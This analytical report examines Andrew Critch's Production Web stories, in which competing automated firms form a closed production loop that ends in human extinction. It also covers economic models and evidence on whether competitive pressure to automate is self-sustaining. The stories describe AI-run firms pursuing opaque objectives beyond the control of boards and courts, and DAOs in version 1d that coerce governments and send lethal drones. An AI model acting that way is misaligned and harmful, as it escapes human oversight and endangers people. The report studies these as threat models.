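# How competition among firms sustains itself in Andrew Critch's 2021 Production Web stories

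## What happens in the Production Web stories

The Production Web is a fictional network of automated companies that supply one another with everything they need and can run without outside input. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which he posted on 31 March 2021 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI risk researchers publish. In his stories, companies hand their management and work to software and robots because their rivals are doing the same. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, and eventually humanity dies out. Nobody plans this, and no single person or AI system causes it.

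Critch worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital and as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he joined Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He wrote the post for people who study existential risk, the risk that AI ends humanity. Four months earlier he had urged the same readers to think more about settings with many AI systems and many interested parties, but he had given no concrete account of how such a setting could kill everyone. The stories provide one. They deliberately offer no remedy. Critch thinks the problems are tractable but does not try to prove it there, since bad things can happen whether or not anyone knows how to stop them.

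The word "multipolar" in Critch's title is jargon from AI futurism. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a glossary entry by Raemon and Dakara on the AI Alignment Forum, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. The opposite is a "unipolar" scenario, with one superpower.

### Version 1a, step by step

An automated firm is a company in which software and robots make the decisions and do the work, whether or not it still has a human board. Version 1a starts in an economy with no automated firms and ends in one where nearly all firms are automated.

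1. AI researchers publish an algorithm that joins language processing to planning. Competing tech companies build "management assistants" on it, programs that analyse a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that they can let the software run their staff directly, down to settling quarrels.
2. The software spreads through nearly every industry and takes over management jobs, sometimes the chief executive's. Companies that leave most decisions to people begin to fall behind. This is competitive pressure: the loss of sales, capital or partners that a firm suffers when it is slower or dearer than its rivals.
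3. The most automated firms close deals faster, handle more of them at once and bargain more inventively. A small economy of trades grows up among firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, together with "precision manufacturers" whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. These industries form a closed production loop: their outputs cover all of one another's inputs, so they need neither human workers nor human customers.
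4. One firm in the web develops an engineering version of the assistant, which can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these firms. The workers leave with very generous retirement packages.
5. Goods and services become plentiful and very cheap. Human-run banks are now too slow for the firms, which switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail that used to tell them what a company was doing.
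6. Board members, worried and overwhelmed, can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts are little help, because it is hard to show harm from a company that sells good things for next to nothing.
7. People finally agree that the firms are pursuing the wrong objectives, which the software learned from early business practice and which nobody can read. By then the facilities are everywhere, they are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. No one can stop them.
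8. The firms no longer have to keep people content, and less and less of what they do benefits anyone. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen run down until humans cannot survive.

Life gets better for most of this plot, which is part of why nobody acts, and no machine attacks anyone. But some steps are much better supported than others. Each move up to step 5 has a clear business reason that a reader can evaluate. Critch covers the last two steps in only a few sentences, and he does not describe how a particular company, overseen by its board, decides to keep using up the water its own shareholders drink.

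### What changes in the other versions

In version 1b, companies automate engineering before management. The early software is a coding assistant that works from plain-language instructions, and companies that do not automate their software development fall behind. Some companies also use the assistant to build negotiating software. Later, a firm in the web automates management by developing a program that decides what to build next and instructs the coding software.

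In version 1c, the institutions adapt. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of transactions. Regulators demand regular reports on what the firms spend and how society will benefit, but business moves to countries with looser rules. When citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, officials find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who live off them.

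Version 1d spans about two years. A fictional company called CoinMart releases a digital currency and free bargaining software, which developers use to build "decentralized autonomous organizations" (DAOs). In this story, DAOs are pieces of software that find and broker business deals on their own. By day 150, they have arrangements with almost every major company. By the end of the first year, one of them is giving away 100,000 solar-powered houses a day. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth's surface with factories that build more factories.

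Version 1d is the weakest of the four illustrations of competition among firms. Its DAOs run anonymous news sites that leak selected facts to push companies into deals, and they send lethal drones to heads of state who are reluctant to give up their nuclear weapons. An organisation that can coerce companies and governments in this way is no longer winning on price and speed. Versions 1a to 1c reach their closed loop through ordinary purchases and contracts, so the argument about competition has to rest on them.

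### Competitive pressure as a control loop

Critch changes who automates what, and when, across the versions of the story, but the ending stays the same. He infers that something the versions share causes this ending, and he identifies it as competitive pressure to produce. He describes that pressure as a control loop, which corrects disturbances the way a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature, whatever cooled it. In the economy, the disturbance is a company that keeps a slow human step in its work. It loses orders, then either drops the step or shrinks. Over time, faster production processes displace slower ones, including those done by humans.

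If this is right, the details of the stories matter little. Managers may lose their jobs before or after engineers, and banks may automate themselves or lose out to automated rivals. Either way, machines end up doing the work, and one can predict this without knowing how it will come about. Explaining the disaster by the many agents involved suggests giving each of them a strong preference for keeping humans alive and in charge, while explaining it by competitive pressure suggests reducing that pressure or introducing more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other. Critch regards the two explanations as compatible, much as chemistry and biology are compatible accounts of a body, and he wants both kinds of remedy.

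The variations make the hypothesis precise, but their similar endings are not evidence for it, since one author wrote all four stories and 1b and 1c reuse most of the text of 1a. Critch comes close to conceding this when he remarks that a reader who finds the stories easy to picture probably already finds the market forces in them realistic. One reviewer, writing under the post, ranked it among the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios, but objected that almost every version assumes that a large part of the economy can and will make the most efficient change available. The reviewer argued that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can push back. A control loop can be real and still too weak to matter, like a thermostat wired to a very small heater. Critch does not estimate the loop's strength or say what a "tolerable level" of competitive pressure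 would be in any given industry.

Competitive pressure is self-sustaining if it persists even though no one wants it, because any firm that resists loses ground. It is also self-amplifying if each firm that automates increases the pressure on the others. The control loop alone makes the pressure only self-sustaining. In the stories, it becomes self-amplifying through step 3, where automated firms do better by dealing with each other.

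Critch calls this kind of pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process". His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. Different people may lead at different moments without changing the destination, which makes it agent-agnostic. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, commented as tkgilbert that in these settings market roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than the choices of particular firms do.

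Critch names several forerunners, including two from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. "Moloch", from a 2014 essay, is Alexander's name for whatever keeps a system going that everyone in it hates. The "ascended economy", from Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), is a network of companies that runs without people. In the smallest version, one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two trade forever whether or not anybody wants either product. Alexander doubted that such a loop would form except by accident. He reasoned that the first companies have to sell to humans, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of customers should end in a person, and nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. Critch's stories contain a possible answer, which is that the loop can form without anyone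 wanting it, provided that each firm gains a little by choosing the faster supplier and the faster customer.

### The summary of 2023

Critch returned to the story two years later with Stuart Russell, a fellow computer scientist at Berkeley. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort the ways in which AI could harm a whole society by asking who is accountable for the harm. The Production Web falls under "diffusion of responsibility", where no one group is. Their real-world precedent is the flash crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many different companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage. Critch and Russell condense the Production Web into four steps:

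1. AI technology spread during a period when it was helping its users.
2. Humans gradually handed control to AI systems, because competitive pressure pushed institutions (a) to work faster by automating internally and (b) to close deals faster by preferring fully automated partners.
3. People could not agree on when, or how far, to slow the development down or stop it.
4. Once the production loop had closed, the companies in it had no incentive from production or consumption to protect human well-being, and eventually they did harm.

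Step 2 of the retelling is more precise than anything in the original because it separates two pressures that the 2021 text combines. Under (a), a company suffers because its rivals are cheaper and quicker. Under (b), it suffers because potential partners would rather not wait for it, and this loss grows with every partner that automates. The retelling is also blunter about companies that insist on human workers, since nearly every company in it either becomes fully automated or closes.

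In the softer ending, humanity sees the danger and has to decide when and how to physically shut the web down. At best, the result is decades of economic dislocation and deprivation, possibly famine. At worst, it is war with the companies, or extinction before anyone mounts a defence. Critch and Russell use algal blooms, which live on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poison swimmers as a side effect, to show that production can run without people. To show how dependence can trap a species, they describe ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else and end up guarding the tree. These comparisons make the ideas easier to understand, but they don't show how likely companies, which start out with owners and customers, are to develop in the same way.

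In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction, mostly through what he now calls "industrial dehumanization". He placed four fifths of that chance between 2030 and 2040. These are personal forecasts, without a model that a reader could check. He also expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to go along willingly with the replacement of humanity and to gain power as they do, whereas the process in the 2021 stories needed no such people. If the process does need them, competitive pressure alone is not enough, and the case that it could happen without anyone wanting it is weaker.

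The original version depends on four claims about firms. First, firms must have no real choice about automating. If a firm could keep its human managers and still prosper, the plot would fail at step 2. Second, competitive pressure must keep reinforcing itself, or it could settle at a level that people can live with. Third, obedient AI must not be enough to protect people. Even a system that follows the instructions of its principal (here the board or shareholders it acts for) and doesn't deceive them must still end up running a company that serves nobody. This claim is the most open to dispute. Within a week of the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He called it similar in many ways to Critch's, but wrote it as a picture of what happens if alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want, turns out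 to be hard. Fourth, owners, courts and governments must all be unable to stop the process, even though everyone involved would be better off surviving.

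## Why each firm automates although all would gain from restraint

A firm can have no real choice about automating even if its rivals never threaten to put it out of business. This happens whenever automating is more profitable for the firm than holding back, whatever its rivals do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. When automating is the dominant strategy for every firm in an industry, they can all automate and all end up poorer, even if each firm foresaw the result.

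In an example with invented numbers, five shops sell to the same town. A shop that replaces a worker with software saves 30 cents per dollar of that worker's wage, and the worker then spends 50 cents less across the five shops. The shop that automated loses only a fifth of those sales, 10 cents, so it gains 20 cents overall, while the other four lose 10 cents each. Every shop has the same incentive, so all five automate. Each then saves 30 cents but loses 50, leaving it 20 cents worse off than if none had automated. A shop that refused on its own would be even worse off, losing 40 cents of sales and saving nothing.

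The 40 cents that the other shops bear are an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two prisoners who each do better by informing on the other, but who both serve longer if they both inform than if they both keep quiet.

### The automation game

In March 2026 the economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas published a mathematical model of this trap, *The AI Layoff Trap*. Their sector has $N$ identical firms with the same number of tasks each, and every firm chooses the share $\alpha$ of its tasks that it hands to AI. Three more quantities matter:

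- $s$ is the saving per automated task, the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI.
- $\ell$ is the demand lost per automated task. It equals the wage, times the part of the wage that the worker does not recover from a new job or from benefits, times the part of their income that workers spend on this sector's products.
- $k$ is integration friction. The first tasks are cheap to hand over and the last ones are expensive, so automating a share $\alpha$ costs the firm $k\alpha^2/2$ per task.

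Write $\alpha_i$ for one firm's choice and $\bar\alpha$ for the average over all firms. Compared with a sector in which nobody automates, the firm's profit per task changes by

$$s\,\alpha_i - \ell\,\bar\alpha - \tfrac{k}{2}\alpha_i^2 .$$

The saving depends on what the firm itself does, but the lost demand depends on what everyone does. Now let the firm automate slightly more. It gains $s$, it pays extra friction of $k\alpha_i$, and it loses $\ell/N$ in sales, because the missing customers would have spread their money over all $N$ firms. It stops where the gain equals the two costs, which gives the equilibrium rate:

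$$\alpha^{\text{eq}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}.$$

A single owner of all $N$ firms would count the whole of $\ell$, since sales lost by one firm would come out of the same pocket as sales lost by another. That gives the cooperative rate, the one that maximises the firms' joint profit:

$$\alpha^{\text{co}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k}.$$

The two rates differ by $\ell(1 - 1/N)/k$. These formulas hold when both rates are between 0 and 1. If a formula gives a value below 0, the rate is 0 (no automation), and if it gives a value above 1, the rate is 1 (full automation).

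The condition for the equilibrium rate does not include what rivals do, so a firm does not have to guess their plans and would not change its own if it knew them. This is why talking doesn't help. Even if all the chief executives agreed that restraint would raise profits, each would still earn more by breaking an agreement to hold back. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is easier, because once people agree on a side, nobody gains by driving on the other.

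The five shops are the special case without friction ($k = 0$), where each firm automates everything or nothing. Full automation is then each firm's dominant strategy whenever $s$ exceeds $\ell/N$, but if $s$ is also smaller than $\ell$, the firms would jointly do best with no automation. With friction, some automation usually benefits every firm, but competition leads them to automate more than is jointly best.

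### A worked example

In this example, the wage is 1, the saving $s$ is 0.7, the lost demand $\ell$ is 0.35, the friction $k$ is 1 and there are 5 firms. The value of $\ell$ assumes that workers recover 30 per cent of a lost wage and spend half of their income in the sector. The results below were calculated from the formulas, not taken from the paper, and do not describe any real industry.

Each firm automates 0.7 − 0.07 = 63 per cent of its tasks. The firms would do best as a group if each automated 0.7 − 0.35 = 35 per cent. The table shows one firm's profit per task, relative to a sector without automation, when it and its four rivals each choose one of these two rates.

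| | Rivals automate 35% | Rivals automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm automates 35%** | 0.061 | −0.017 |
| **Firm automates 63%** | 0.100 | 0.022 |

Each firm earns 0.061 if all five hold back, but only 0.022, about a third as much, if none does. But a firm that defects while the others hold back earns 0.100, and a firm that holds back while the others don't gets −0.017, which is worse than if AI had never arrived.

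Moving from the top row to the bottom row adds 0.039 in both columns, so a manager has the same reason to defect whether or not they trust the rivals. When one firm defects alone, the other four together lose 0.078, twice what the defector gains.

Workers lose too. Their income per task, including what they recover after losing a job, is 0.755 at the cooperative rate and 0.559 at the equilibrium rate. Falk and Tsoukalas prove that, in their model, over-automation always leaves both owners and workers worse off than they would be at the cooperative rate. Over-automation is therefore not a transfer from labour to capital, and even owners who cared only about profit would want to end it.

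### Why more rivals and better AI widen the gap

A monopolist bears the full loss of any demand it destroys, so the gap is zero when $N = 1$. With two firms the gap is half of $\ell/k$, and it approaches $\ell/k$ as $N$ grows. If the worked example had fifty firms instead of five, they would automate 69 per cent of their tasks and each would earn only 0.002 more per task than with no automation, because competition would use up almost all of the gain.

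In the model, over-automation is therefore worst in fragmented industries with many small sellers, not among the companies that usually come up in talk of AI and power. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for it in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks.

"Better AI" can mean cheaper AI or more productive AI. Cheaper AI raises $s$, which raises the equilibrium and cooperative rates by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. More productive AI, which produces more units per task than a worker does, gives firms another reason to automate. A firm that automates more than its rivals now also produces more and takes a larger share of the sector's sales. When every firm does this, however, their shares don't change. Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. The equilibrium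 rate rises, but the cooperative rate doesn't because customers have no more money to spend than before, so the gap widens.

In the model, the market does not correct itself when profits fall and firms leave. Entry and exit determine how many firms there are, but each remaining firm still bears only its own fraction of the lost demand. Falling wages help somewhat more, because they make workers cheaper relative to AI and so reduce what a firm saves by automating. But wages would have to fall almost to the cost of the AI to remove the problem altogether, and workers would then have little left to spend.

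### Which remedies work in the model

Falk and Tsoukalas test each remedy by whether it changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. Most of the popular remedies fail or only partly work. The next table applies their formulas to the worked example. Its numbers, like the earlier ones, were calculated for this report.

| Remedy | Share firms automate | Best joint share | Gap in points |
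|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Basic income | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Tax on capital income | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Workers receive all profits | 58% | 35% | 23 |
| Workers recover 65% of lost wages, not 30% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 14 |
| Binding pact of four firms out of five | 42% (outsider 63%) | 35% | 7 (outsider 28) |
| Tax of 0.28 per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A basic income adds the same amount of spending to the sector however much the firms automate. It raises everyone's profit and living standard, but it does not change whether a firm earns more by automating a task or by leaving it to a worker. It could even widen the gap a little by attracting new firms. A tax on capital income also fails, because it takes the same percentage of profit whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice stays the same.

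Sharing profits with workers weakens a firm's incentive to automate, because some of the profit comes back as sales. The effect is too small because most of those sales go to other firms, which is also why no firm would start sharing voluntarily. Retraining addresses the lost demand directly. If it worked so well that displaced workers earned more than before, the externality would change sign and firms would automate too slowly.

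Voluntary bargains look more promising, because firms harm each other. A firm's deal with its own workers can't solve the problem, since most of the damage falls on rival firms outside the deal. A pact between firms can, but only if all of them join. In the table's four-firm pact, each member earns 0.044 per task while the outsider earns 0.081, so every member would rather be the outsider. Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms cannot easily see how far a rival has automated. Retaliation is also weak, because a company that has already rebuilt itself around AI will not undo the change.

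The argument against pacts is less tight than the rest of the model, which has only one period. People and firms that meet again and again do sometimes keep agreements that a one-off game would break. The paper answers this in a few sentences on irreversibility and large numbers, without modelling it, and for an industry with three or four big firms the answer may well be wrong. (Real attempts at such agreements come up later, with law and regulation.)

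The remedy that does work is a tax on each automated task equal to $\ell(1 - 1/N)$, the part of the lost demand that falls on other firms. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging polluters for the harm they cause. In the example the tax is 0.28, and firms then choose 35 per cent automation on their own. Their profits depend heavily on who gets the revenue. If the state returns it to the firms in equal lump sums, each earns 0.061, the same as under cooperation. If the state gives it to workers, who spend half of it in the sector, each firm earns about 0.012. If none of it returns to the sector, each firm loses 0.037. Both results are worse than the 0.022 that each firm earned when they competed without the tax, so firms may oppose the only remedy that works, even though they would all gain from restraint.

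### Objections to the model

In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht attacks the idea of a spiral in which AI causes layoffs, layoffs reduce spending, and firms respond with yet more AI. He is criticizing a Citrini Research scenario that Falk and Tsoukalas cite, not their model. In that scenario, the spiral has no natural brake. Albrecht argues that prices are an obvious one, because when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more.

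Albrecht's point is a good answer to a runaway spiral, but firms in the model settle at a fixed rate of automation. The model also already includes falling prices. If the same goods come to market and customers have less money, each unit sells for less, which helps buyers but doesn't raise the firms' revenue. Albrecht's point does apply to welfare. The model measures welfare in money, and Falk and Tsoukalas concede that this understates what people gain when more productive AI makes goods cheaper. An owner whose profits fall by a tenth while prices fall by a fifth is not obviously worse off.

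Another doubt is whether the money firms save by automating leaves the sector, as the basic model assumes. If owners spend half their profits on the sector's products, the gap in the worked example shrinks from 28 points to 23. It disappears only if owners spend enough to make up for everything the workers no longer buy.

The whole result also depends on workers recovering less than they lose. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that after past technological changes, the economy often eventually reabsorbed workers at higher wages, but they rely on evidence that people who lose their jobs suffer large and lasting losses of earnings. That evidence is about the displaced individuals, whereas the model's result depends on the total income of workers in the economy, which can recover through new jobs that go to other people even if those who were laid off never catch up.

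In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, the writer and campaigner Santens (2026) accepts the paper's account of the trap and its automation tax but rejects its treatment of basic income. He would let companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for example through a four-day week at full pay or through lower prices. The paper's claim about basic income is narrower than the headlines about it. It covers only an unconditional payment out of general revenue, and the paper warns against applying it to every basic income design.

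Tsoukalas has replied to the more excited coverage. According to NDTV's *AI Layoff Trap*, he said that the paper neither predicts a crash nor opposes AI, and that it is about the incentive to automate, whereas most of the debate is about what to do afterwards. The paper's telltale sign of the trap would be profits that fall while firms lay people off in large numbers, but it says that displacement has not yet reached the scale at which one could expect to see this. Falk and Tsoukalas have proved that the trap can exist under stated assumptions, but they have not measured it.

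### How far this supports the Production Web

The model makes Critch's first claim precise. Firms can understand a collective harm, dislike it and talk about it, and each still have sufficient reason to keep automating. The pressure sustains itself without any mistake, malice or misaligned software. John Ganz, in Unpopular Front's *marx keynes and ai*, connects the model to Marx's much older version of this idea, that competition coerces individual capitalists whatever they would prefer.

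But the model and Critch's stories describe different harms. Falk and Tsoukalas's firms suffer because their former workers stop buying things, while people in the Production Web stories die from the loss of water, farmland and oxygen. Workers in the stories leave with very generous retirement packages, and goods become plentiful and cheap. If the packages fully replace the lost wages, $\ell$ is zero, the equilibrium rate equals the cooperative rate, and no firm has automated too much by the model's measure. The closed production loop also removes the model's problem, since firms that sell to each other do not need household customers.

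The model therefore supports only the form of Critch's argument. One could let $\ell$ stand for environmental damage per automated task, with each firm bearing $1/N$ of it, and the algebra would be the same. But that step needs its own defence, because a fall in sales shows up in a firm's accounts and grows smoothly with automation, while the exhaustion of drinking water may do neither. It also threatens owners' lives, not just their profits, so they might act against their rivals to prevent it even if they would not do so to avoid a modest loss of income.

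The basic model also leaves out most of what competitive pressure means in the stories. Every firm gets an equal share of the sector's sales, however slow or expensive its production, so a firm that keeps its workers loses no customers to faster rivals. It forgoes the savings from automation and suffers from the general fall in spending like every other firm. Competition matters in this model only because it spreads that fall over more firms. The extension with more productive AI is closer to Critch's stories, because a firm that falls behind loses sales to its rivals.

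In both versions of the model, the pressure to automate does not grow as other firms automate. In the basic model, a rival's automation lowers a firm's profit but doesn't change its gain from automating one more task, which is 0.039 in both columns of the profit table. In the extension, a firm gains less from pulling ahead as the whole sector automates, because total spending falls and the other firms' output is already large. Falling wages weaken the incentive further. To get self-amplifying pressure, Critch needs something this model lacks, such as automated firms that prefer to trade with each other.

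The model alone does not determine whether a firm that refuses to automate can survive, because that depends on the firm's profit margin. In the worked example, a firm that automates nothing while its four rivals automate 63 per cent of their tasks earns 0.176 less per task than it did before AI. A firm that used to make a profit of 0.3 per task would still be profitable, but would earn less every year. One that used to make 0.1 would lose money and go bankrupt unless its owners kept covering the loss.

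## How quickly markets remove firms that keep human managers

A loss-making firm closes only when its owners or lenders stop funding it, which can take years. The Production Web story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes faster change, with most firms replacing all their workers within a few years. Firms that still have human managers must close, shrink or copy their rivals, and these responses take very different amounts of time.

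### Closing, shrinking and copying

A firm closes when its sales no longer cover the costs it would save by closing, and nobody will finance the difference. A company with paid-off buildings and machines can keep going at prices that would ruin a newcomer. To drive it out, its rivals also need enough capacity to take over its customers. Otherwise, prices stay high enough for it to survive.

A firm can also lose market share while remaining profitable. For it to lose share, customers must notice a better offer and be free to switch, and rivals must be able to grow. If the rivals' advantage is small, the loss is slow. Suppose human-managed firms start with 90 per cent of a market, and automated firms' sales grow by 5 per cent a year relative to theirs. The human-managed share then takes about 90 years to fall to 10 per cent. With relative growth of 25 per cent a year, it takes about 20 years.

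Companies can copy a rival's automation without first losing sales. Their managers only have to believe that it helped the rival, and be able to buy or build the same thing. In Critch's stories, competing vendors sell the management software, so a company could plausibly adopt it within months. The company keeps its owners and board, and only its managers leave. This fits version 1a, where fully automated companies still have worried board members. Copying is also the only route that is clearly quick enough for the plot.

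Adam Shimi, who mentors newcomers to alignment research, was apparently the reviewer who objected that big companies can stay inefficient and that customers can push back. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, a round-up of LessWrong's yearly review of old posts, prints the main review under his name. The reviewer raised the objection in a follow-up answer, but conceded there that more work on the scenarios could probably deal with most of these factors.

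A big company's reserves delay its closure, and loyal customers protect its market share. But reserves do little to delay a switch to automated management, since a company with money to spare can buy new software sooner than a struggling one. Customers can delay the switch if they know who or what manages the company and care enough to leave. Shimi's objection is therefore strong against a story in which automated firms drive the others out of business, but much weaker against one in which the others automate too.

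### Selection without intent

Competition can favour automated firms even if no manager decides to automate. Alchian (1950) made the general argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, where he objected to the usual assumption that firms maximise profit. A manager who cannot foresee the results of each option cannot know which will be most profitable. But firms that make profits still stay in business and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking.

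Armen Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long the only cars still moving are on that road, although none of the drivers knew about the petrol. Another of his examples is very close to Critch's control loop. Wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he does not adjust his workforce in response. Firms that happened to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labour per unit of capital, even if no individual firm changed anything. Cheap management software could have the same effect on an industry, even if all its managers said they would never use it.

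This kind of selection is weaker than the selection in the stories. Alchian stresses that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits. It also competes only with its actual rivals, which may be inefficient too. Firms with human managers therefore face no pressure from automated competition until somebody builds a fully automated company that works. With so many start-ups, it seems likely that somebody will try, but the attempt may fail.

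Survival alone is weak evidence that a firm chose the right kind of management. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Luck might likewise explain why a company did well under human managers ten years after its rivals had automated, or why an automated company thrived in its first decade.

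In Alchian's account, managers often copy successful companies because they know too little to work out the best policy themselves. They can see which companies are doing well, and they adopt whatever those companies seem to have in common. Copying also protects them from blame, since a manager who breaks with the usual practice and fails looks reckless. But it can spread a practice that had nothing to do with the success of the firms that started it. If the most admired companies use AI to run their staff, others may follow whether or not those companies are admired because of AI.

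### How much inefficiency markets tolerate

Economists have found large productivity gaps between competing firms. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) surveys studies of "total factor productivity", the output that a producer gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. In narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile produces on average 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In an industry where the gap is one standard deviation above average, the ratio is about 2.3. Studies of China and India found average ratios of more than five to one.

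These numbers are evidence against the idea that a modest advantage quickly drives competitors out of a market. If plants can stay open while a competitor gets twice as much output from the same inputs, then a company whose human managers make it 10 or 20 per cent less productive than an automated rival is well within the range of gaps that firms already survive. The comparison is rough, because total factor productivity is whatever output the measured inputs do not explain, so it also picks up better machines, more skilled workers and, in most data, higher prices. Some plants that look very unproductive may be more viable than they appear. A new disadvantage would also add to existing ones, and another 10 per cent could be enough to close a firm that is barely breaking even.

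The gaps also last, though the same plants do not always stay at the bottom. In the studies that Syverson cites, 60 to 80 per cent of a plant's productivity lead or lag carries over to the next year. A plant 30 per cent below its industry's average would be 18 to 24 per cent below it a year later and, if the same rate held, 2 to 10 per cent below it after five years. These figures cover only plants that stayed open, and errors in the data make gaps seem to close faster than they do. The spread within an industry can still remain wide for decades while plants change places within it. Unlike an ordinary laggard's disadvantage, that of a company that refuses to automate on principle would not fade as managers learned from their mistakes.

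Markets do favour more productive firms, as Critch's argument requires. Syverson reports that these firms are more likely to survive than less productive competitors in the same industry, and that this holds in almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied. The movement of business towards more productive firms, including through closures and new entrants, also accounts for a substantial part of economy-wide productivity growth. Critch's control loop therefore exists, but in ordinary times it is slow enough to leave a twofold difference in productivity between firms that make the same thing.

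### Customers who prefer people

Efficiency is only part of what keeps a firm in business. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied industries where they could see each producer's prices and physical quantities separately. Most earlier research used only revenue, which doesn't distinguish producers that make a lot from those that charge a lot. They found that technical efficiency and demand affect survival separately, and that revenue-based research had understated both effects.

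So markets select for profit, and a producer can be profitable because it is cheap to run or because buyers want what it sells. This gives Shimi's point about customers some empirical support. If an automated firm can sell a haircut for 18 dollars and a human-managed salon has to charge 20, the salon survives as long as enough people will pay the extra 2 dollars. This is harder to imagine for steel, because a builder who buys girders rarely knows who runs the mill, and a company that buys on behalf of shareholders has little reason to pay more for human management. Customers are therefore likely to protect human-managed firms most in shops and personal services and least in materials and construction, where Critch's web starts.

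Foster and colleagues found that young producers charge lower prices than established ones, so revenue data understate how efficient the newcomers are. If the first automated companies also compete on price, their sales may look unimpressive for a while even though their costs are far below everyone else's. A human-managed firm that watched only their revenue would notice the threat late.

How strongly markets select among firms also depends on how much competition there is. In *Trade Reforms and Market Selection*, Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues studied a Colombian trade reform that changed tariffs by different amounts in different sectors. They split the profit margins of manufacturing plants into productivity, demand, mark-ups and input costs. All four helped explain which plants closed, and their effect was stronger where international competition increased. Weak plants that tariffs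 had protected became more likely to close, even if they performed no worse than before.

Syverson's gaps are therefore only limited reassurance, because they persisted when firms mostly faced competitors like themselves. A wave of automated entrants could do to human-managed firms what imports did to Colombian plants. Nobody knows how large the effect would be, since a tariff cut exposes a sector to foreign firms that already exist and work, while nobody has yet run an economy with fully automated firms.

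### AI adoption in 2025 and 2026

Most American companies still do not use AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 18 per cent of firms reported using it in November 2025 and about 22 per cent in July 2026. That is quick growth for a business technology, but the figures include firms that make any use of AI, such as a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot but is far from being an automated firm.

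Large companies have gone further. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 per cent of companies with more than a billion dollars in revenue were scaling up AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

Earnings are a poor test of competitive pressure. If every company in an industry cuts its costs and then its prices, customers get the benefit and nobody's profits rise, yet a company that stayed out would have lost business. An adopter with flat earnings may therefore have wasted its money, or it may have avoided a fall in earnings. The survey results can't distinguish between these cases because companies reported how they are doing, not how they would have done without AI. The companies may be copying one another out of fear,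 which would fit Alchian's prediction that firms will take up a practice before anyone can show that it is profitable.

Evidence of measured loss would be firms without AI losing more sales, or closing more often, than firms in the same industry that use it. Even this comparison could mislead, because companies that are already growing have more money to spend on new technology, and their growth would then look like a result of it. A design like the Colombian one would be more convincing. If going without AI became riskier specifically in sectors where competition had increased for an unrelated reason, successful firms' greater spending on technology could not easily explain the pattern. The Census and McKinsey figures include no such comparison. They show that adoption is spreading, which the stories require, but not how much of it is due to actual losses.

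Fear of losing customers can push a whole industry to automate even if no firm has lost any, so the early steps in Critch's stories can happen sooner than the productivity research would suggest. But that fear can also fade. A manager who automated because everybody else did will have second thoughts if the results are poor and the admired companies start hiring people again. An actual cost advantage doesn't go away when opinion changes, so for the pressure to sustain itself over decades, at least some of it has to come from real losses.

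### Whether slow selection only delays the ending

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the slow view much further. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades because people, organisations and institutions can change only so fast. They compare AI to electricity, which took roughly forty years to show benefits in productivity figures because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. They also argue that companies have commercial reasons to keep people in charge, since an AI system that nobody can supervise makes too many expensive mistakes.

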